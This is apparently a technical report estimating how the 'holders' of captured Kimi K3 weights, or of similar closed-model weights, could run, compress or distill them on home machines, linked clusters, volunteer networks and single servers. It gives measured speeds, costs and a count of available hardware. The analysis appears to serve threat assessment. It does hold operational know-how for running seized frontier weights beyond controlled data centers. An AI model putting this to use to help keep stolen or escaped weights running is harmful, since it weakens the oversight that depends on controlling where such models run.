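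Because of this unevenness, a group that wanted K3 only for programming might be able to remove many more experts than qtum did, after calibrating on a large amount of code. qtum estimated that removing 96 experts per layer would eliminate only about 1.2 percent of the activity in a typical layer but 3.4 percent in the worst one. It didn't release such a version. Removing experts doesn't make K3 much faster, because each token still passes through 16 of them.

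### Training a smaller model on K3's output

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. The student learns more from each token if it also trains on the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible tokens. Anyone with the teacher's weights can record these probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model may hide them.

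Suppose the holders want to distill K3 into an existing open model with 27 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of K3's answers. Generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student takes about 1.6 × 10^20 by the rule of six. A graphics card doing 10^14 useful FLOP per second could train the student in about 19 days if it had enough memory, but the weights, gradients and optimizer data would fill about 270 gigabytes under the scheme Moonshot used for K2. Training only an adapter on a 4-bit copy of the student, whose weights fill about 14 gigabytes and fit on a gaming card, would take 12 or 13 days.

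Writing the billion tokens is harder. One copy of K3 producing 10 tokens per second would need more than three years. QuantTrio measured 800 to 900 tokens per second for its compressed K3 on a server with eight H200s handling 64 requests at once. At that rate, the job would take about two weeks. The same text would have cost $15,000 at Moonshot's launch price while the data centers were still available.

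The holders could avoid some of this writing by having the student write the answers and using K3 only to assign a probability to each token. K3 can then process the answers as it would a prompt, which suits machines with slow memory much better than generating them. This works most easily if both models use the same vocabulary. Moonshot used a version of the method to combine nine specialized models into K3, according to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, a summary of the company's technical report.

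Training on a model's own answers can also repair some of the damage from quantization. In *Right On Q* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 67.6 percent at full precision and 16.1 percent after 3-bit GPTQ. A 3-bit version trained this way reached 60.8 percent, and a 2-bit version 45.2 percent. The holders couldn't easily do this with all of K3's weights, because they would need as much memory as a training cluster has.

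A student usually ends up weaker than its teacher. One of Prejzner's three models was a 7-billion-parameter version of the 11-billion-parameter one, made by removing parts of it and then distilling. It was about a third smaller, and at 3 bits it scored 0.463 on the tool-use tasks, compared with 0.716 for the larger model. A 27-billion-parameter student would be 99 percent smaller than K3, and a billion tokens couldn't transfer all of K3's knowledge to it. Training a student from random weights would be infeasible, because it would need trillions of tokens and QuantTrio's server would take about 37 years to generate one trillion.

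Distillation makes the most sense for a narrow task that the holders repeat constantly, such as translating one kind of document or sorting incoming reports. Two weeks on a borrowed server would give them enough examples to train a student model that could run on many computers too small to hold K3.

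## Measured speeds on ordinary computers, alone and linked

People have run copied weights at home before. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it gave only to approved researchers. A week later someone shared them publicly. A week after that, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Within days another user ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token.

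In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model under the name "miqu". Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer. People could run it the day it appeared, because the files were already compressed and in llama.cpp's format. The 4-bit file was about 41 gigabytes, small enough to fit on two gaming cards. But the leak contained only compressed versions, so anyone fine-tuning the model had to start from rounded weights.

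Software was ready for K3 almost as quickly. According to qtum, a user had a compressed version running in a modified llama.cpp the day after Moonshot AI released the weights, but that user had rented a server with eight data-center GPUs. The 861-gigabyte version of K3 is more than twenty times the size of the largest LLaMA model, which took up about 40 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### Keeping most of the model off the graphics card

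A gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of fast memory. If a model is too large to fit, offloading keeps the rest of it in the computer's main memory or on its drive.

If the experts are in main memory, the software can copy each one to the card when a token needs it, or leave it there and have the computer's ordinary processor do the arithmetic. Copying is slow because the link between the card and the rest of the computer carries only about 32 gigabytes per second, while a high-end gaming card reads its own memory at about 1,000 (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DALI*). Each K3 token needs about 17 gigabytes of compressed experts, which would take about half a second to copy over that link.

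llama.cpp therefore leaves these experts in main memory and uses the ordinary processor. This works fairly well during generation, when each expert handles a single token. During prompt processing, an expert may have to handle hundreds of tokens, and then the card's faster arithmetic can make up for the time spent copying.

DALI decides between the two for each expert as the model runs. It estimates how long the card and the processor would each take, then divides the experts so that both finish at about the same time. It also predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts copying them early. Zhu and colleagues found that, on models much smaller than K3, it generated text about four times as fast as llama.cpp on average, but only 1.3 times as fast as the best earlier system of this type.

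Copying delays are harder to hide in larger models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2027), in *RAPIDMoE*, calculate that moving eight experts for one layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes 12.3 milliseconds, but generating ten tokens per second allows only 1.64 milliseconds per layer. Their system keeps a rough version of every expert on the graphics cards, at 1.75 bits per weight, and stores corrections in main memory. For each token, the processor applies the corrections only to the experts that matter most.

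This system generated text up to 3.5 times as fast as earlier ones and scored about the same on tests as an ordinary 4-bit model. However, the graphics cards need enough memory to hold all the rough experts. Wang and colleagues ran a model with 671 billion parameters on a machine with seven RTX 4090 gaming cards. K3's rough experts alone would take up almost 600 gigabytes, about the memory of 24 such cards.

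Offloading to a drive needs much less memory. SQLite Cloud's program WARP, first released as WASTE, keeps only the always-used weights in memory and fetches K3's experts from the drive.

### Kimi K3 on a single machine

WASTE's developers reported on Moonshot AI's discussion page for K3 that the first release generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about an hour and 40 minutes. A later version reached 0.6 tokens per second, which would shorten the time to a little under an hour.

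Reading experts from the drive took 53.5 percent of the time in the first release. A drive twice as fast would therefore have raised the speed only from about 0.33 to 0.45 tokens per second. Much of the remaining time went to arithmetic with the experts.

The same program is much more practical with a smaller model. It ran Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, at 8.9 tokens per second using only 8 gigabytes of memory.

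More memory doesn't help much if K3 still doesn't fit. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes, twice as much as the MacBook, but OakMind AI's *Kimi K3 NVFP4* reports a speed of 0.16 tokens per second on it. The first token took six and a half minutes to appear. In one test, the model took 26 minutes to write 256 tokens about a mathematics problem and reached the token limit before it got to an answer. An AI-written review of WASTE had predicted 0.8 to 1.2 tokens per second for this machine.

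The Spark was running a less compressed version of K3 with different software, and only a fifth of the experts it needed were in memory. At about 4 bits per weight, it would have needed to read about 22 gigabytes from its drive for each token. That works out to roughly 3.5 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of what the MacBook's drive can deliver.

A workstation with 512 gigabytes of main memory and two RTX 6000 cards was hardly any faster, at 0.23 tokens per second, according to 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. This was probably because the model was still too big to fit in memory, so the computer had to keep reading parts of it from its drive.

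Another user generated about 4 tokens per second on a machine with 768 gigabytes of main memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports a reading speed of 50 to 70 tokens per second, with the model in a format called Q2_K. Reading 100,000 tokens of code at 60 tokens per second would take about 28 minutes, and writing a 2,000-token answer would take about another eight.

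Both 0dev pages summarize other people's posts, and the standard speed test crashed on the larger machine, so the figure of 4 is approximate. It may also be a little low for this hardware. The Q2_K version that qtum describes is 865 binary gigabytes, while the main memory and the two cards hold 832 in total. If the user ran that file, some of it had to stay on the drive, which would fit the report that generation sped up as the model ran.

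Results for Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter relative of K3, suggest that 4 tokens per second is about right. *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5* reports that K2.5 runs at 10 to 13 tokens per second on a server-type processor with 768 gigabytes of memory. K3 has a little over three times as many active parameters, so a similar machine should run it at 3 or 4 tokens per second.

The holders could also choose a smaller model. Willison (2026) reported that K2.5 ran at about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory that streamed experts from its drive. One developer ran Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. antirez, who created the Redis database, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio. The model generated 10 to 13 tokens per second and read prompts at 150 tokens per second. He called this usable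 for certain tasks.

### Two ways to split a model

A group without one big machine can link several smaller ones.

The simplest way to run the model on several machines is to split it by layer. With four machines, each would hold about 23 of K3's 93 layers. The first machine runs its layers and sends a list of 7,168 values to the second, and so on. At two bytes per value, the list is only about 14 kilobytes, so even a slow connection can carry it quickly. But the machines work on each token in turn, so with only one request, three of the four are idle at any moment.

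AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) reports a test in which the company linked four desktop computers, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, over ordinary network cables. Together they ran a roughly 2-bit version of Kimi K2.5 and generated 8 to 9 tokens per second, but took four minutes to process a prompt of 16,384 tokens.

The other way, called tensor parallelism, is to split every layer. Each of four machines holds a quarter of each table of weights and does a quarter of the multiplications. All four read from memory at the same time, so one copy can in principle run four times as fast. However, each machine ends up with only part of every sum, so the machines have to combine their results before going on, usually once after the attention step and once after the experts.

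For K3, that is about 186 exchanges per token. If each took 300 microseconds, the exchanges alone would take 56 milliseconds per token and limit the speed to about 18 tokens per second, however fast the machines were. At 50 microseconds each, they would take about 9 milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds each, a plausible delay between two homes, they would take more than five seconds.

### Linked Macs

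Apple added remote direct memory access (RDMA) in December 2025 to shorten these delays. RDMA lets one machine write straight into another's memory, whereas data normally passes through several layers of network software before a program can use it. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, reports that RDMA cut the delay between Macs from 300 microseconds to less than 50.

Jeff Geerling and Max Weinbach each ran Kimi K2 Thinking on four linked Mac Studios lent by Apple, which had 1.5 terabytes of memory in total and a combined price of just under $40,000. Weinbach got 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with direct memory access (*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, 2025). Geerling got about 30.

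The time per token therefore fell from 200 milliseconds to 40. K2 has 61 layers with two exchanges in each, so this saved about 1.3 milliseconds per exchange. That is several times the delay Geerling quotes for the old connection, but each exchange among four machines probably involves several messages.

Geerling also used Qwen3 235B to compare the two ways of splitting a model. With llama.cpp, which gives each machine whole layers, the model ran more slowly as he added machines. With Exo, which can divide every layer among the machines and use direct memory access, it ran faster as he added them, reaching 32 tokens per second on all four.

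The connections were unreliable, partly because Geerling was using prerelease software, and he had to reboot the whole cluster repeatedly. *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios (MLX + JACCL / Thunderbolt 5)*, a later guide to running another Kimi model on two Macs, also describes many hours of work and several reboots. No switches exist for these cables, so every Mac must be connected directly to every other one.

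K3 needs more memory than K2. Alex Ziskind, who tests computers for running AI, ran an 817-gigabyte version of K3 on four linked Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The cluster read prompts at 238 tokens per second and wrote at 14.7, according to *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, an account of the test by MindStudio, which sells AI software. The machines cost about $16,000 each, or around $64,000 in total.

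MindStudio explains that the split has to divide the model's dimensions evenly, which rules out three machines. Neither K3's 7,168 values nor its 896 experts can be divided evenly by three. Two machines should be able to hold the model, although they would probably run it more slowly. MindStudio says two would not leave enough room for a long text, but that seems doubtful, since K3's stored context takes up only 29 gigabytes at its maximum length and each Mac was using only about 200 of its 512 gigabytes.

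SQLite Cloud's compressed K3 requires reading 44 gigabytes per token. Four of these Macs can together read that much about 74 times per second, five times the speed Ziskind measured. Communication between the machines probably explains part of the gap. Ziskind's version may also have kept the always-used weights at higher precision, which would require reading more data per token.

Ziskind then had the cluster build a web application with sample data, a dark mode and basic tests, which took about four hours. MindStudio's *Kimi K3 on 4 Mac Studios vs Abacus AI Supercomputer* reports that Abacus AI's cloud service, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, finished the same task in about 15 minutes. Both applications worked.

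This sixteenfold difference reflects different models and agent software as well as different hardware. The cluster could have written at most about 212,000 tokens in four hours. At the single-user speeds LMSYS measured for K3 on data-center GPUs, writing that many would take 31 minutes, or about eight with speculative decoding. So K3 itself would probably have been many times faster on a server, even before counting reading time.

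### Sixteen small machines

The full K3, with no further compression, has also run at someone's home. A forum user called ciprianveg linked his eight DGX Sparks with his brother's eight, for a total of 2 terabytes of memory. At their 2025 launch price of $3,999 each, the sixteen machines cost about as much as Ziskind's four Macs, not counting a network switch. Another forum member put the cluster's power use at just over 2,000 watts, which two ordinary American household circuits can supply.

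The first tests gave a misleading figure of more than 21 tokens per second because K3 was stuck in a loop. A draft model can easily guess repeated text, so speculative decoding looked much more effective than it was. After fixing this, ciprianveg got about 15 tokens per second with short texts and 8.8 with 64,000 tokens of context. *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, the forum thread about the project, reports that after a day of real use he found the cluster too slow for a coding agent.

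A newer draft model and other software changes brought the speed with short texts back up to 21 tokens per second, this time on normal text. ciprianveg measured 13 tokens per second at 60,000 tokens of context and 11 at 120,000, and said the cluster was starting to be usable for coding. The cluster read prompts at 611 to 684 tokens per second, more than twice as fast as the four Macs, but the wait after a new prompt of 120,000 tokens was still almost three minutes.

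| Hardware | Price | Size of K3 version (GB) | Reading (tokens per second) | Writing (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, 64 GB | A few thousand dollars | 982 | 0.47 | 0.32–0.34, later 0.6 |
| One DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 at launch | 1,611 | Not reported | 0.16 |
| Workstation, 512 GB, two RTX 6000s | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.23 |
| Workstation, 768 GB, two RTX 5090s | Not reported | About 930, if qtum's file | 50–70 | About 4 |
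| Four Mac Studios, 2 TB | About $64,000 | 817 | 238 | 14.7 |
| Sixteen DGX Sparks, 2 TB | About $64,000 at launch prices | 1,560 | 611–684 | 21, falling to 11 with long texts |

Smaller models need far fewer of these machines. Two Sparks ran GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, at 20 to 30 tokens per second with speculative decoding, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*. *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound* reports that four Sparks ran Qwen3.5-397B at 37 tokens per second for one user and 94 in total for four users.

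Software also affects speed. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports 6.3 tokens per second for GLM-5.2 in llama.cpp on four machines of the same type. GLM-5.2 has more than twice as many active parameters as the Qwen model, but this explains less than half of the sixfold difference in speed.

### Sharing a model over the internet

People can still split a model by layer across computers in different homes. Petals was the first well-known attempt to do this with volunteers' machines. *Petals* (2022) describes how the user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold every layer. The system ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second on gaming graphics cards.

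That was a good result at the time. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues calculate in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) that a single card fetching a similar model from main memory, a method called offloading, would need at least 11 seconds per token. BLOOM and its contemporaries used all their weights for every token, so offloading had to move the entire model each time, while Petals sent only a few kilobytes between machines. Offloading is more competitive for K3 because K3 uses less than 4 percent of its weights for each token.

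Later systems have mostly tried to make better use of the same connections. *Parallax* (2025) points out that Petals assigned requests to machines without an overall plan, and tests an alternative on volunteers' computers with models of up to tens of billions of parameters.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how distance affects speed by splitting a 30-billion-parameter model across three computers with RTX 5090 cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. They processed 32 requests together. Sending values from one machine to the next took 58 milliseconds, compared with 10 in a data center, and accounted for 57 percent of the total time.

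BloomBee puts as many layers as possible on each machine so that data passes between machines fewer times, and it leaves out machines with very slow connections. It also compresses the values without losing information and sends one group of requests while the card works on the next. It processed up to 1.76 times as many tokens per second as Petals and another earlier system.

### One slow copy or many

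Suppose 31 people each have a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. They split the 861-gigabyte version of K3 so that each card holds three layers, or about 28 gigabytes. The time for one trip between machines follows a formula from Chen and colleagues:

time per trip = network delay + (requests sent together × bytes per request) ÷ connection speed

If the delay is 30 milliseconds and each connection carries 100 megabits per second, sending one request's 14 kilobytes takes about 31 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues put the computing time for one layer on a desktop card at 1 to 3 milliseconds, so three layers might take 3 milliseconds. Each machine then adds 34 milliseconds, and a token takes just over a second (31 × 34 milliseconds) to go around all 31 machines.

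One copy would therefore generate about 0.95 tokens per second. Infinitely fast cards would raise this to only about 1.04, because nearly all the time goes to network delay.

But each card works for only 3 milliseconds out of every second, so it can process other requests in the meantime. With 31 requests spread along the chain, each still gets 0.95 tokens per second, for a total of about 29. The machines can also send several requests together. Sending four takes 57 kilobytes, which adds only a few milliseconds per trip.

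| Requests sharing the chain | Requests sent together | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 31 | 1 | 0.95 | 29 |
| 124 | 4 | About 0.8 | About 100 |

Memory eventually limits the number of requests, because each one needs its own stored context on every card. Slower home connections also limit how many requests' values the machines can send together. At 20 megabits per second, the low end of the range that Chen and colleagues give, sending the values for four requests would take 23 milliseconds instead of 5.

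Thirty-one laptops, each running SQLite Cloud's program at 0.6 tokens per second, would produce about 19 tokens per second in total with no network. So a chain of gaming cards is a real improvement for a group with many independent tasks, such as summarizing a large archive. Someone waiting for a single answer would get it from the chain in a little over half the time one laptop would take.

Speculative decoding could help that person more. If the cards checked seven drafted tokens on each trip around the chain, as vLLM did on a server, one copy might write code at 3 or 4 tokens per second. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary speculative decoding made their system slower overall because the drafted tokens filled the connections, and they had to discard the least promising drafts before sending them. But with only one request in the chain, the connections have plenty of room.

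Fewer, larger machines would help even more. Two 512-gigabyte Mac Studios in different houses could hold this version of K3 between them, and each token would need two trips instead of 31. Reading the weights would take about 54 milliseconds and the trips would take about 62, which would limit the speed to 8 or 9 tokens per second.

### When a machine drops out

Long chains of computers break often. If each of 31 home computers has a 1 percent chance of disconnecting in any hour, the chance that at least one disconnects is 27 percent during a one-hour task and 92 percent during an eight-hour task.

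Losing a machine also means losing the stored context for its layers. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of all the values it has sent to each part of the chain. If a machine disappears, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it those values so that it can rebuild the missing context. The other machines don't have to repeat any work.

For K3, the values for 100,000 tokens would take up about 1.4 gigabytes for each machine in the chain. Sending them to a replacement would take about two minutes at 100 megabits per second and almost ten minutes at 20. K3's stored context for the same text is unusually small, at about 100 megabytes for three layers. Sending a saved copy of the context instead would take about eight seconds at 100 megabits per second, but any tokens since the last copy would need processing again.

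Either method works only if another machine already has the right layers. A new volunteer would first have to download 28 gigabytes of weights, which takes more than half an hour at 100 megabits per second. Keeping one spare for every part of the model would double the group from 31 computers to 62. The spares could run a second chain while they waited, but each time one replaced a lost machine, the group would run fewer copies of the model.

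## What server hardware adds, from one machine to a data center

A single server with eight data-center accelerators holds a whole model, with fast links between the chips. It generates text for one user several times faster than the best home clusters do. Its greater advantage is that it can generate text for dozens of users at once with little extra reading from memory.

### How batching works

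To generate one token for one user, a server running the released K3 has to read about 137 gigabytes of weights. About 111 gigabytes are weights that every token uses, and the other 26 are experts. If 64 users each need a token, the server can generate all 64 in one pass through the model. It reads the 111 gigabytes once for all of them, so each token's share of that 111 is less than 2 gigabytes.

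The experts are harder to share because different users' tokens mostly go to different ones. If every token chose its 16 experts at random, the number in use in each layer with B users would average:

experts in use = 896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)^B)

The term raised to the power B is the chance that none of the tokens needs a particular expert.

| Users | Experts in use per layer | Gigabytes read per pass | Gigabytes read per token |
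|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 | 137 |
| 16 | 224 | 473 | 30 |
| 64 | 613 | 1,100 | 17 |
| 256 | 887 | 1,540 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 896 | 1,560 | 1.5 |

With 64 users, a conventional model that used the same 137 gigabytes for every token would need only about 2 gigabytes per token. K3 needs 17 because most of the experts in use are handling only one or two tokens each. A mixture-of-experts model needs less data per token for one user than a conventional model of the same total size, but it takes far more users to get the full benefit of batching.

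Adding users raises total throughput until the chips reach their arithmetic limit. Nvidia's B300 can do about 625 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to read one byte. A 4-bit weight takes up about 0.53 bytes with its scaling factor and needs two FLOP per token, so an expert would have to process about 170 tokens each time its weights are read to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity. Each token uses only one in 56 experts, so reaching 170 tokens per expert would take more than 9,000 users.

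Memory for stored context usually runs out long before that. According to LMSYS, K3 needs 27 kilobytes per token of text, plus 54 megabytes per request on each of eight chips for the fixed-size summaries. A coding agent with 100,000 tokens of context therefore needs about 3.1 gigabytes, and 9,000 such agents would need 28 terabytes.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators because K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share fast links. Suppose an operator has 64 B300s, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. If they were split into eight separate servers, each server would need its own copy of the weights. That would leave 5.9 terabytes in total for context, enough for about 1,900 of those coding agents. If all 64 chips shared one copy, 16.9 terabytes would be left, enough for about 5,400.

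Sharing the weights among more chips also makes each pass faster. When nearly every expert is in use, eight chips together have to read about 1,560 gigabytes per pass. Each chip reads 8,000 gigabytes per second, so a pass takes 24 milliseconds and no user can get more than about 41 tokens per second. Sixty-four chips could read the same weights in 3 milliseconds.

In this arrangement, called expert parallelism, each of the 64 chips holds 14 whole experts from every layer. For every token, in each of 92 layers, the system sends the token's values to the chips that hold its experts, then collects the results. The vLLM project warns that slow links between the chips can limit the speed of each user's output, so operators prefer systems such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked chips.

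Real systems gain less than this calculation suggests, because each chip often keeps its own copy of the 72 gigabytes of attention weights. On 64 chips, the extra copies would take up 4.5 terabytes, and reading them would add about 9 milliseconds to each pass. The linked chips would still have twice as much room for context as the separate servers, but a group that wants to run 20 copies of the model doesn't need room for 5,000.

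### What one server can do

One current server is enough for the full K3 model. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 743 gigabytes free after loading K3. Eight AMD MI355X chips also work, according to vLLM, but eight of Nvidia's older B200s have about 25 gigabytes too little memory to load the model.

Openzeka (2026), a distributor of Nvidia hardware, measured K3's speed on one server with eight B300s.

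| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 |
| 32 | 35 | 1,126 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 |

With 64 users, each person's text arrived about a quarter as fast as with one user, but the server produced 17 times as much text in total. The time between tokens rose from 9.5 milliseconds to 31. By the calculation above, reading additional experts accounts for about 15 of the extra 21 milliseconds.

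Openzeka's prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long, and longer texts lower these speeds. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a hosting company's account of its own tests, used prompts of 8,192 tokens. One B300 server wrote 552 tokens per second for 16 users and peaked at 907. Umans also tested a pair of B300 servers, with one reading prompts and the other writing answers. The pair reached 1,163 tokens per second with 64 users, and each user still received at least 32 tokens per second once writing began.

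LMSYS replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, many with more than 100,000 tokens of context, on eight GB300 chips. At first, every chip kept a full copy of the context, which left room for only 1.5 million tokens, and throughput collapsed at 16 sessions. LMSYS then divided the context among the chips, which raised the capacity to 12.2 million tokens. The same hardware could then run 48 sessions and write 541 tokens per second in total, or about 11 for each agent.

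In Openzeka's test with vLLM, speculative decoding helped only when the server had few users. It raised the speed for one user from 101 to 188 tokens per second, made no difference at 16 users, and cut total throughput at 64 users from 1,759 to 717 tokens per second because the server was checking many drafted tokens that it then rejected. LMSYS reduced this waste by checking only the drafts most likely to be accepted, which raised throughput by 68 percent in a chat test with 256 requests. The holders of a captured model could turn speculative decoding on for a single urgent task and off when the server is busy.

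Servers also process prompts much faster. Umans gave two B200 servers a prompt of about 1.05 million tokens, and the first word of the answer appeared after 151 seconds. The home cluster of sixteen DGX Sparks would need at least 25 minutes to process a prompt of that length.

Older servers do much worse with the full model. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers, which rent for $64 per hour. Spheron cites a similar system that wrote 5.8 tokens per second for one user and 14 in total for four users, slower than the sixteen Sparks. H100s can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so they have to convert the weights first. Spheron says each chip also had only about 3.6 gigabytes left for the context, which grows with the text.

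Poor software may be partly to blame. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra write in *AgentX* (2026) that Nvidia and the developers of vLLM have not concentrated on making K3 fast on this generation of chips. Compressing the model also helps. QuantTrio got its 800 to 900 tokens per second from a single server with eight H200s, which are from the same generation.

### What 6,083 tokens per second means

Some published figures for K3 are much higher. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by SemiAnalysis, a research company that tests AI hardware, reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second, and 2,027 when each gets 200. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many chips it used. The results probably come from single servers with eight chips, because the company's *Running Kimi K3 on B200* mentions several servers working together and the B300 page doesn't. Such a server would process about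 48,700 tokens per second when each user gets 50, and 16,200 when each gets 200.

Nearly all of these are prompt tokens. The test replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*. The server takes most of the input from stored context. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, the request has 234,900 stored tokens, 1,600 new tokens to read and 390 to write.

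If 444 of every 142,460 tokens are output, a chip that handles 6,083 tokens per second produces only about 19 output tokens per second, and the whole server produces about 150. The true figure could be two or three times higher, because the average answer length can't be determined from medians. At 150 output tokens per second, about three agents would be writing at any moment, each at 50 tokens per second, while others waited for their tools.

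SemiAnalysis' method would also give the sixteen Sparks an impressive score. At their measured speeds with long texts, they would need about 2.5 seconds to read the 1,600 new tokens in the example and 35 seconds to write the answer. Counting the stored tokens, they would process about 6,200 tokens per second, roughly the same as one B300. A server with eight B300s would therefore do about as much of this kind of work as eight such clusters, and would deliver each user's text more than four times as fast.

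### Cost and energy per token

A fair comparison counts only written tokens and uses texts of similar length. The sixteen Sparks cost about $64,000 and draw 2 kilowatts. If they ran day and night for four years, with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hardware and electricity together would cost about $2.17 per hour.

SemiAnalysis puts the retail rent of a B300 at $3 per hour, or $24 per hour for eight. Quilici and colleagues' test fleet uses about 2 megawatts for a little over 1,000 chips, which suggests roughly 16 kilowatts for an eight-chip server.

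The closest comparison for a large installation is a GB300 NVL72 rack. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that the rack processes 32 percent more tokens per chip than the B300 and costs about 20 percent less per token. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* measures how many coding agents a megawatt can support. Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports about 61,000 for the rack and 21,000 for a B300 server. That test didn't use K3, but it suggests that the rack could be up to three times as energy-efficient.

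| Hardware and use | Texts | Cost per million written tokens | Written tokens per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Sparks, one user | Short | $29 | 38,000 |
| One B300 server, one user | Short | $36 | 42,000 |
| One B300 server, 64 users | Short | $3.80 | 400,000 |
| Large installation (estimate) | Short | $3 | 520,000 to 1.2 million |
| Sixteen Sparks, one agent | Long | $55 | 20,000 |
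| Eight GB300 chips, 48 agents | Long | $12 | 120,000 |
| Large installation (estimate) | Long | $10 | 160,000 to 350,000 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on the rental price. Spheron listed a server with eight B300s at $53.92 per hour in November 2026, and using that price would more than double the costs for a single server. The energy figures are more useful for people who can no longer rent hardware, though they assume that the server always draws full power.

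With only one user, the server is no more efficient than the home cluster, but with many users it generates six to ten times as much text per kilowatt-hour. A large installation is only about 1.3 to 3 times as efficient as one busy server. A large data center's advantage over a single server therefore comes mainly from having thousands of servers.

### Where the holders could run copies

A server with eight B300s is an ordinary commercial product. Dell lists one of its standard servers, the XE9780, as compatible with Moonshot AI's model. A university, hospital or company could run such a server in its server room if it could supply about 16 kilowatts of power, roughly what 13 American homes use on average, and remove the resulting heat. A room designed for office servers might need new wiring and cooling.

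| Hardware | Version of K3 | Running copies | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 768 GB of main memory and no accelerators | Compressed | 1 | 3 to 4 (estimate) |
| Four servers with 32 H100s | Full | 4 | 3.5 |
| One server with eight H200s | Compressed to 2.5 bits | 64 | About 13 |
| Two servers with sixteen B200s | Full | 16, with 8,192-token prompts | 23 |
| One server with eight B300s | Full | 64 with short texts, or about 48 coding agents | 27, or about 11 |
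| One rack with 72 GB300s | Full | About 570 coding agents (estimate) | About 11 |

Universities that do AI research are the most likely of these places to have suitable accelerators already. A university with a few H200 servers could run a couple of hundred compressed copies. One with a single H100 server would probably do better with GLM-5.2, which is about 400 gigabytes and would fit in the server's 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A full rack of GB300s draws around 144 kilowatts, so it would need a computing center rather than a server room.

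A hospital or company whose servers have no accelerators could run perhaps one slow copy on each machine with enough memory. That might be useful for overnight work on documents, but a coding agent would spend most of its time waiting. Buying one B300 server would help far more than linking dozens of existing machines. However, each of the server's eight chips holds a different part of the model, so if one fails, every copy on the server stops.

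These numbers may also roughly apply to some closed models. Quilici and colleagues put K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, though Anthropic hasn't published their sizes. A captured model with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each would take up 2.8 terabytes, so its holders would need two B300 servers, or one if they compressed the weights to 4 bits.

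## Whether enough hardware exists outside large data centers

One server with eight B300s can run 64 copies of K3 at once if the texts are short, while a typical gaming computer can hold only a few percent of the model in memory. The total number of copies the holders could run depends on how many machines of each kind exist outside the large data centers. Nobody publishes a full count, but surveys of gamers, sales figures and Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are enough for a rough one.

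### Gaming cards

Steam, an online store for PC games, surveys its users' computers every month. In November 2026, 35 percent of the surveyed computers had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21 percent had 12, 17 percent had 16, and 2.3 percent had 24, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). A year earlier, 0.59 percent had 32 gigabytes, according to Steam (2025).

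Turning these shares into numbers of cards requires knowing how many people use Steam. Valve, which runs Steam, reports a peak of 42 million users online at once, according to GamesMarket, so Steam has at least that many users. AleksandarK's *Steam Breaks its Own Record* gives two monthly totals: 132 million, which Valve has confirmed, and more than 220 million, which comes from PC Gamer. The estimates below use 132 million, with 42 million and 220 million as the low and high ends of the range.

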